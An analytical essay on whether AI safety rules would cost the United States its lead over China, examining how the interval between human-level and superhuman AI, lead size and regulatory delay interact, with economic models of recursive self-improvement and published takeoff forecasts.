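# How the time between human-level and superhuman AI affects what safety rules cost a country in competition

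## The claim that safety rules would lose the AI race

A common objection to safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) is that they would slow the country that adopts them and let a rival overtake it. In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China. The rules would bind the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters of the rules hope to prevent AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and, in the most extreme case, systems that people can no longer control. Whether the objection holds depends on three lengths of time: how long AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman, how far ahead the leading country is, and how many weeks or months the rules would delay that country.

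Officials in the second Trump administration and their allies have made the objection a theme of policy. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, applauded him on the day of the hearing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a programme for cutting red tape published in July 2025, opens by placing the country in a "race to achieve global dominance". Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post of 21 September 2026, quoted in The Conversation's *Trump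 backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

Some Democrats argue in similar terms. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his warning alongside remarks by Vance and Cruz. Some politicians who worry about China still see a need for some rules. Speaking in Ireland in September 2026, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without naming any, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" that would not make the country lose its edge, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

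That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic broke with the president by calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that it looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The debate will move to Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control with plans for several AI bills, which Trump could veto (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

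### How large is the effect?

Slogans about winning the AI race don't include an estimate of how much safety rules would set a country back. The essayist Scott Alexander tried to make one in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and concluded that the effect was "too small to matter". He splits the race into three layers: computing power, the general models trained with it, and the applications that firms and governments build on those models. On his figures, America has about ten times China's computing power, which mostly determines the quality of models. The safety rules then under discussion would add perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. A country that could train a model ten times as large as its rival's without the rules could therefore still train one about 9.8 times as large with them. He says China expects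 to trail on models for years and hopes to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, drones and schools sooner.

Alexander thinks it's uncertain whether safety rules would hurt or help the United States in the race. Rules that make companies report how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) also help keep out Chinese spies. Tracking devices on chips would expose smuggling. Visible American caution might strengthen the officials in Beijing who want caution too, and modest rules now might prevent a panicked crackdown after an accident. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't measure any of them. He grants that much stricter rules would be a different case if they came after China had solved its chip shortage, which he guesses will happen in the 2030s.

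Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these premises but rejects the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he first objects to the unit of measurement. Facebook's legal department has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He gives no figure for the slowdown, and he allows that the lawyers presumably prevent enough harm to be worth it. His objection is still sound, because a company can spend very little on a rule that delays it for a long time, and Alexander expresses his percentage in money, even though he includes an allowance for delay and added complexity.

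He also worries that China may not stay relaxed about being behind. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at essentially all cognitive work), and the Chinese government has often redirected capital quickly once it saw a strategic opening.

Krishnan then lists five unknowns: how fast AI improves once it nears human level, how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, how many firms hold the best systems, how much rules slow developers, and how soon China catches up. Four settings for each give 1,024 possible futures. He had Anthropic's model Claude choose the probabilities and did not claim that the result was accurate, so the exercise is useful for laying out the possible futures but not for judging how likely each one is. In Krishnan's analysis, Alexander is right in only some of them. If AI starts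 to improve itself and the race is close, every month counts, and rules that slow developers appreciably are a disaster. If America has a durable lead, being six months slower might be fine. If AI improves gradually, the outcome may depend on applications, where lawyers and paperwork could do more damage than any test of a new model.

### Which rules, and which race

This section concerns safety rules meant to prevent mass-casualty events and loss of human control. Alexander describes the rules in California, New York and a federal proposal as of late 2025. The largest companies would have to publish a safety policy and a statement of what their models may and may not do, test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, tell the government if it can, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A year later the list had grown. Associated Press' *Beyond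 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the leading ideas in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

These proposals differ greatly in how much they slow a company down. Writing and publishing a safety policy takes staff and money, which is the compliance cost, but a company can do it while training continues. An audit causes more delay if the company must wait for the auditor to finish before taking the next step. Limits on speed work entirely by delay.

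Rules on discrimination or copyright are different from safety rules, although political speeches often treat them as the same thing. Alexander gives the example of the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people, such as a school, a hospital or an employer, to assess the system every year for "algorithmic discrimination", notify the people affected and let them appeal. This burden falls on the application layer, meaning the use of AI in firms, services and armed forces, whereas the safety bills mostly concern the model layer, meaning the building of general models. Krishnan doubts that legislatures will keep the two separate. He points to a Washington bill on deepfakes, a Californian bill on disclosing training data and a Utah bill requiring chatbots to identify themselves, each with different requirements. His complaint is fair for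 American AI law as a whole, but it doesn't show that testing models for biological-weapons capability slows down a hospital's use of AI.

The word "competitiveness" is equally vague. It can mean being first to build superhuman AI, earning the most from wide use of AI across the economy, or having the stronger armed forces. The Action Plan promises both economic competitiveness and national security. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts a podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it is hard to speak of a race when the United States and China want such different things from AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that "speed wins" in military AI.

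A rule can hurt a country in one of these ways without affecting the others. A three-month hold on the next model postpones first arrival, while factories and armies keep using the models they have. Colorado's law does roughly the reverse. Krishnan thinks the stakes also depend on how powerful AI becomes. If it stays "mundane", losing means ending up like Europe, which he considers bearable, but if it becomes something like a god, losing is permanent.

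### Critics who reject the race

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think it is wrong to call AI competition a race, mainly because it has no finish line. Military and economic competition in AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race, and the leader's gains soon reach everyone else. They argue that the only lasting way to "win" would be to use a temporary advantage to disable the rival permanently, by conquest or a credible threat of annihilation, and no politician who talks of winning has asked voters to approve that.

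Their evidence is about diffusion, the follower's gains from the leader's work through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but DeepSeek had a comparable model out four months later. The two authors acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories and hands-on skill, which are harder to copy than ideas.

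When knowledge leaks to rivals, a country gains less from loosening its rules to get ahead, but its lead is also small enough that a modest delay could erase it. This problem is avoided if slowing the leader also slows the follower. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom The Conversation cites, compares America to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it. Chinese firms train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, so when American firms slow down, Chinese firms do too. How far this holds depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on copying. In Arbel and Tokson's own account of o1, Chinese laboratories innovated for themselves once they knew that reasoning models worked.

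Gilad Abiri, another law professor, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the policy of giving up oversight to win it the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules actually hold back innovation, and the extra speed leaves the country safer on balance, and he denies all three. His argument about innovation is the hardest to apply to AI because, as he notes, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental law.

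Arbel and Tokson concede that their opponents could be right in one case, if an AI system good enough to improve itself compounded its advantages so quickly that a lead became permanent. They doubt this would happen, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, the race does have something very like a finish line, and the value of a month's lead depends on how quickly AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

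### Three lengths of time

Human-level AI, loosely, does most intellectual work about as well as capable people do, and superhuman AI does it better than the best of them. Neither term has an agreed definition, so an estimate of the time between them means little unless it specifies both endpoints. Associated Press describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Congressman Ro Khanna, who wants a treaty with China to pause the most advanced work, defines artificial general intelligence almost identically, as "AI that exceeds human capabilities", in IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. Many other people use that term for AI that only matches humans. Under Khanna's definition of general intelligence and Associated Press's definition of superintelligence, there would be no time between the two milestones. Forecasters tend to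 be more exact. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, often measures from an "Automated Coder", AI that automates the coding work of AI research, and several models end the period at "top-expert-dominating AI", which surpasses the best human experts in every domain.

Four terms are needed to compare the lengths:

- The interval is the time between human-level AI and superhuman AI. Forecasters call the passage itself "takeoff".
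- The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now.
- Catch-up time is how many months the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. A follower six months behind needs only three if it covers the ground twice as fast as the leader did, and twelve if a shortage of chips halves its speed.
- Calendar delay is the number of days or months by which a rule postpones the next capability level.

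Suppose the leader has a raw lead of six months and both countries move at the same speed, so catch-up time is also six months. A safety rule delays the leader by three months, once, at some point between human-level and superhuman AI. The follower has no such rule. Month 0 is when the leader reaches human-level AI.

| | Interval of one year | Interval of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches superhuman AI without the rule | month 12 | month 120 |
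| Leader reaches it with the rule | month 15 | month 123 |
| Follower reaches it | month 18 | month 126 |
| Part of the interval the follower still has ahead of it when the leader arrives, without the rule | 50% | 5% |
| The same, with the rule | 25% | 2.5% |

In both cases, the leader still arrives first, but the rule cuts its lead from six months to three. The three lost months are a quarter of the time between human-level and superhuman AI in the one-year case, and a fortieth in the ten-year case.

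A rule could still erase the lead over a ten-year interval if it delayed the leader repeatedly. If it caused a three-month delay every year, the lead would be gone after two years, and the leader would reach superhuman AI in month 150, two years after its rival. Ten years would also give the leader time to repeal the rule or negotiate a common one, and its rival time to build its own chips.

The table is also based on steady progress, with AI improving by the same amount in every month of the interval. If better AI speeds up AI research, systems improve far more in the later months than in the early ones, and the capability gap between two countries that stay six months apart keeps growing.

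## What makes the interval short or long

The length of the interval depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own development. If people keep doing most of the research, progress from human-level to superhuman AI might continue at roughly the pace of recent years. If AI systems take over the research, each generation helps to build the next, and later progress could be much faster than earlier progress. This loop is research feedback, which much of the literature calls recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form in 1965, as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

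### How the loop works

Suppose an AI company has a model that can do research as well as its staff. The company runs many copies of the model on its chips. The copies propose changes to how the company trains its models, write the code and test the results. Some changes let the next model do the same work with less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make each copy a better researcher. The company then uses the new model to develop its successor.

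Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens attempting research tasks that would take a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Today's leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models and that OpenAI uses all its chips for research, leaving none to serve customers.

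A company can use better software almost as soon as it exists, but better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The case for a short interval therefore rests mainly on software. Researchers call progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips a "software-driven" intelligence explosion.

New ideas get harder to find as the loop continues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. One is removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once, and the other is finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each round of the loop enlarges the workforce, but it also raises the amount of work the next improvement takes. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work, and fades if it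 doesn't.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists put this comparison into one number, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues derive the condition for acceleration from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, which in simplified form is:

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, for example how much work it gets out of a chip, and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the rate of improvement in A proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to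 A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β, the returns to software research, is above 1.

For a case with returns above 1, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the returns are about 1.39. They assume that software improvements now take 4.5 months to double efficiency. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

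Tadepalli lists a published estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, which is below 1. With λ still at 1.40, β is 1.69, and each doubling takes 22 per cent longer than the one before. The table shows both cases, and the dividing line between them, over nine doublings.

| | Returns of 1.39 | Returns of exactly 1 | Returns of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
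| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 22 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 102 months |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start in the first case, and about a sixth as fast in the last. Nobody has established how many doublings lie between human-level and superhuman AI, so these totals aren't forecasts of the interval.

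The 17-month figure also depends on a questionable λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. Tadepalli and Ord both assume instead that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which keeps λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and the same returns of 1.39, nine doublings take about 21 months.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the returns are above or below 1. The central estimates in Tadepalli's list run from about 0.8 to 4, most of them a little above 1. Ho and Whitfill give a 90 per cent range for each of their three fields, and two of those ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues explain that the historical figures might be too high because companies bought far more computing power over the same years, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from chips. The figures might also be too low, because most of them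 ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training. Ho and Whitfill estimate research labour by counting people who published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way. Even if the returns start above 1, they must eventually fall below it, because software will run into physical limits.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

The equation above leaves out experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, which uses chips. A company with 20 million automated researchers but no more chips than before would probably have many more ideas than it could test. Skilled researchers might get around the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully and running them on small models. But results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, so promising ideas may still need to be tested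 on a large model.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this question using data on AI companies' spending. A firm that can easily replace one input with another buys much more of whichever gets cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution measures the strength of this response. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024.

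Whitfill and Wu's two calculations give conflicting results. The first measures raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and whether progress accelerates would depend on the returns to software research. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

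If the second result is right, a software-driven explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion. More efficient training methods wouldn't remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full-sized model in the same proportion. A one-time improvement in learning from small experiments wouldn't remove it either, because AI researchers would have to keep getting better at this as models grew.

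Neither number deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. It would help most to measure whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but only the companies have the data.

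### Training runs, stubborn tasks and factories

Even with enough chips, the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time one pass around the loop takes its "generation time", and he thinks that most recent models neglect it because they treat progress as continuous. To show what happens when it shrinks, he uses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the work of making chips faster and each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and after four years chip speed is infinite.

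Building factories and training models will always take some time, so Ord expects the time per round of improvement to reach a minimum. He proves that capability then can't become infinite by a particular date, however large the improvement in each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially, because each round can bring a larger improvement than the last. A minimum time per round therefore rules out only the shortest intervals. If three rounds of three months each were enough to get from human-level to superhuman AI, the interval would last nine months. Companies can also shorten a round by improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch.

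AI may be unable to do some research tasks for a long time. If no task can replace another and AI does nine tenths of them, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, but research will speed up by at most a factor of ten, however fast the AI is. Tadepalli builds his model around this problem. He objects that the standard equation lets quantity replace quality, so that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

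His own condition for an explosion is that returns are above 1 for both "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency", the amount of research each chip supplies on those tasks. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any researchers.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. His estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 49 per cent of his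 simulations, both returns are above 1, but he says this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

If Tadepalli is right, hard-to-automate tasks slow progress less than efficiency does. But he gets the 60 per cent figure by fitting a curve to 96 test tasks and assuming it describes all AI research, and the test tasks may be tidier than real ones. He also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

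A shortage of data could slow AI more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier. AI could therefore surpass every programmer long before it surpasses the best experts in all fields. The interval would then be longer if it ends when AI surpasses those experts than if it ends with superhuman programming.

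Chip factories and robots are the slowest part of the system. Top-expert-dominating AI only needs to outdo people at intellectual work, so the interval could end before robots are much use. If better software alone can't produce such AI, progress will have to wait for more chips, and new factories take years to build. AI already helps design chips and might one day run robots that make them, but those robots would have to be built first.

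### How forecasters combine the pieces

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) introduces Tom Davidson's draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, an early attempt to put these forces into one model. In his framework, capability rises continuously as companies use more computing power for training and improve their algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that he divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more training AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing them all. That gap is his version of the interval, although it starts well below human-level AI. As AI takes over more of the tasks, it speeds up the research, which closes the rest of the gap sooner.

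In 2025 Davidson focused on software alone. A paper with Daniel Eth put the returns to software research between 1 and 4. He then worked with Tom Houlden on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which the research organisation Forethought published. Their model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company and follows progress until software approaches its limits. According to the paper's forum version, the model leaves out hardware, spending and the period of partial automation, but treats the dynamics after full automation more carefully than the 2023 model did. Davidson and Houlden end up between the sceptics and those who expect an extremely rapid and sustained rise, and they acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

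The AI Futures Project divides the whole path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over a company's programming, the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it learns to match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself, first becoming top-expert-dominating AI and then superintelligence.

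Taste matters so much in this model because chips are scarce. Once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less because the company can't run more experiments, but better taste gets more out of each one. The fastest simulated runs usually depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In the simulations, going from fully automated research to superintelligence can take as little as months, but in some runs the feedback loop dies out and further progress has to wait for more chips.

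Davidson and Houlden thus put most weight on how quickly software becomes more efficient, and the AI Futures Project on how quickly AI acquires good judgement about research. Past data exist on software efficiency, with the problems described above. Research judgement is harder to measure, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs are based on data, while the rest are intuitive guesses. The model leaves out the automation of chip-making and accounts for the role of data only implicitly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, shortens his own estimate partly because of the chip-making omission, since he thinks a year might be long enough for automated chip-making to matter. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date when it begins.

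METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model as extremely sensitive to one assumption about time horizons, which could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This shift changes when the interval starts more than how long it lasts. METR's alternative drops the distinction between programming and taste, so it can't predict much about what happens after AI has taken over the research.

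Few people work on these models. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill contributed to both the estimates of returns and the study of computing power. When these works agree, they often use the same data and judgements.

### Gan's simpler model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts all of this into a single equation to study what happens when developers slow down. It appears in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), about racing between companies, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), about agreements between countries. Both are preprints with illustrative inputs, several taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

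Gan measures capability with an index, on which the Automated Coder scores 0 and top-expert-dominating AI scores 1. The index rises at this pace:

pace = research productivity × (research share × computing power)^elasticity

Research productivity represents research feedback. It rises tenfold over the interval because better models do better research. The research share is the fraction of a company's computing power used to make models more capable, which is 50 per cent at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan sets the elasticity at ½, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. The term in brackets, raised to the power of ½, is "research capacity", which doubles every 12 months if the research share stays constant.

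To find the arrival date, Gan first divides both sides by research productivity, which leaves only research capacity on the right. Adding up both sides from the start of the interval to its end gives, on the left, the total amount of research needed to get from one milestone to the other. That total is the same whether the company goes fast or slowly. On the right, the research capacity accumulated by month T is proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1), where x is the research share. At full speed x is 0.5 and T is 18 months, and setting the two totals equal gives the formula:

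2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the company halves its research share to 25 per cent, the right-hand side comes to 3.59 and T to 22.1 months, which delays arrival by about four months. With a fixed stock of chips, the delay would have been seven and a half months. The slower company makes up part of the lost time because it reaches each later stage at a later date, when it has more chips.

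The same steps give the time when capability passes the halfway mark. Gan reports that this takes about 15 months in the full-speed case, which leaves about 3 months for the second half. The other rows in the table come from changing one input to the equation at a time.

| | First half of the index | Second half | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
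| Research share cut to 25% | 18.8 months | 3.3 months | 22.1 months |
| Full-speed interval of 36 months | 31.9 months | 4.1 months | 36 months |
| Constant research productivity, interval still 18 months | 11.2 months | 6.8 months | 18 months |

By the end of the 18-month interval, progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start, because research productivity has grown by a factor of 10 and research capacity by a factor of 2.8. Doubling the interval to 36 months adds little more than a month to the time the second half of the progress takes.

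The split into 15 and 3 months follows from the tenfold rise that Gan assumed, not from observation. The index has no natural unit, and its halfway mark is the point at which research has become about 3.2 times as productive. The model cannot predict the interval's length, because Gan sets it at 18 months and adjusts the rest to fit. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the forecasters offer it "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff.

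The equation is more useful for comparing delays. If a company stops its capability research for three months at the start of the 18-month interval but keeps installing chips, it reaches superhuman AI only about 1.1 months late. If it stops for three months from month 15, it is about 2.6 months late, because the extra chips have less time to make up the loss.

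## Forecasts of the interval and the evidence behind them

Gan's equation shows how a delay affects an interval of a given length, but he has to take the length from other people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed ones alongside its model. When Gan looked them up in October 2026, the medians for the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI ranged from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

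The 18 months in Gan's main scenario is the longest of the published medians. He also tries three years, which he calls a slow case. But each of the published forecasts gives at least about a 10 per cent chance that the interval will be longer than 3.6 years, so three years is well within the range that the forecasters take seriously.

The forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project settled on this assumption only in August 2026, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, after admitting that it had been unclear about whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI development. Because the forecasts describe the case without safety rules, they can serve as a baseline for estimating how much such rules would set a country back in competition.

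Most public forecasts concern dates rather than the interval. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. Even if that date were certain, we couldn't infer from it whether superhuman AI would follow by the summer of 2029 or in 2040.

### Blurred endpoints

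The Automated Coder is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project objected that no company will ever face this choice. Losing all its engineers might be catastrophic for a company at first, then a big setback, and finally a saving, and each change could take a long time. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives had all seemed worse.

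The other end of the interval is no more precisely defined. Top-expert-dominating AI must match or beat the best human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and another reader pointed out that 99 per cent of tasks could be much harder to reach than 98. A few months of ambiguity hardly matters in a forecast of a date in the 2030s, but it matters for an interval with a median of nine months, because a three-month disagreement about when the interval began amounts to a third of its length.

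Superintelligence comes later still. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed

The group's earlier takeoff forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. It estimated the time from a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, to superintelligence. The forecasters listed the milestones in between, then estimated how long today's human researchers would need to get from each one to the next and how much AI would speed up the research at each milestone. A simulation used these estimates to convert human research time into calendar time. For example, a step that would take people five years takes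 six months if AI makes research ten times as fast throughout.

In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The model that replaced it in December 2025 forecasts a slower takeoff. In its median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 11 months at the AI 2027 rate and about 30 at the new one. The difference between the models is smaller than this, because the new one also includes growing computing power and further automation of coding. It still gives a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median.

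Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, or judgement about research. The forecasters based the new estimate on how quickly past AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. This is better than the earlier method, which worked backwards from a guess about the first step, but it assumes that research taste will improve about as fast as the abilities measured so far.

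With Eli Lifland's parameter values, the December model reached superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder in 26 per cent of simulations and within three years in 43 per cent. Lifland's own forecast was faster, at 30 per cent within one year and 60 per cent within three. His adjustments, mainly for automated chip-making and a shift to research that needs fewer experiments, moved the median from over three years to between one and three. He also thought that unknown mistakes in the model probably meant takeoff would be slower than predicted, but he gave more weight to the reasons to expect a faster one.

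Kokotajlo expects AI to acquire research taste faster than Lifland expects. In an April 2026 comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that Kokotajlo set the parameter for this rate of improvement at 3.0, while he set it at 2.1. With all of Kokotajlo's settings, the model went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in 1 year. Changing only that parameter to Lifland's value increased the time to 1.75 years.

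In the August 2026 update, the forecasters added the time a company needs to retrain its models with each improved method, which they had previously left out. This made their predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, which made the predicted takeoff faster.

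Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with his own parameters in that update, adjusted the results by hand. He thinks automated chip-making would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no limit, chosen at random with equal chances. He also worried about delays that an idealised model would miss, so he gave each one a 25 per cent chance of a six-month minimum.

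These adjustments are large. Only the simulations without a limit can produce an interval longer than ten years, so the limit alone removes three quarters of the probability the model gave to one. The minimum removes a quarter of the model's probability of an interval shorter than six months. His reasons are sensible, but the sizes of the adjustments are guesses, and they most affect the probabilities of very long and very short intervals.

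### What a larger crowd expects

Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, has asked about the interval since 2020. Its question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from "weak" artificial general intelligence to the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025, the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 to 120 months. The forecast gave a 12 per cent chance of more than 50 years and a 1 per cent chance of a day or less.

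The median forecast on the Metaculus question by the user casens was 42.2 months in November 2024. It had fallen by July 2025, then rose slightly to 32.6 months by late October, with 332 forecasters.

In the older Metaculus question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), the interval ends with a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means a system that answers questions but doesn't act in the world. The median forecast was 19.1 months in February 2025, with the middle half between 5 and 98 months. By the end of October, the median was 21.2 months, according to Metaculus.

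The Metaculus crowd is larger than the AI Futures Project's team and less likely to share one set of assumptions. But its forecasters have less reason to be careful, because Metaculus has scheduled the superintelligence question to resolve in 2200. Unless superintelligence comes much sooner, none of them will find out how accurate they were. The figures are also a year old, so they don't reflect what happened in AI in 2026.

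### Which forecasts can be compared

| Forecast | Start | End | Method | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, October 2026, as reported by Gan | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Published model forecasts | 9 to 18 months | 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years |
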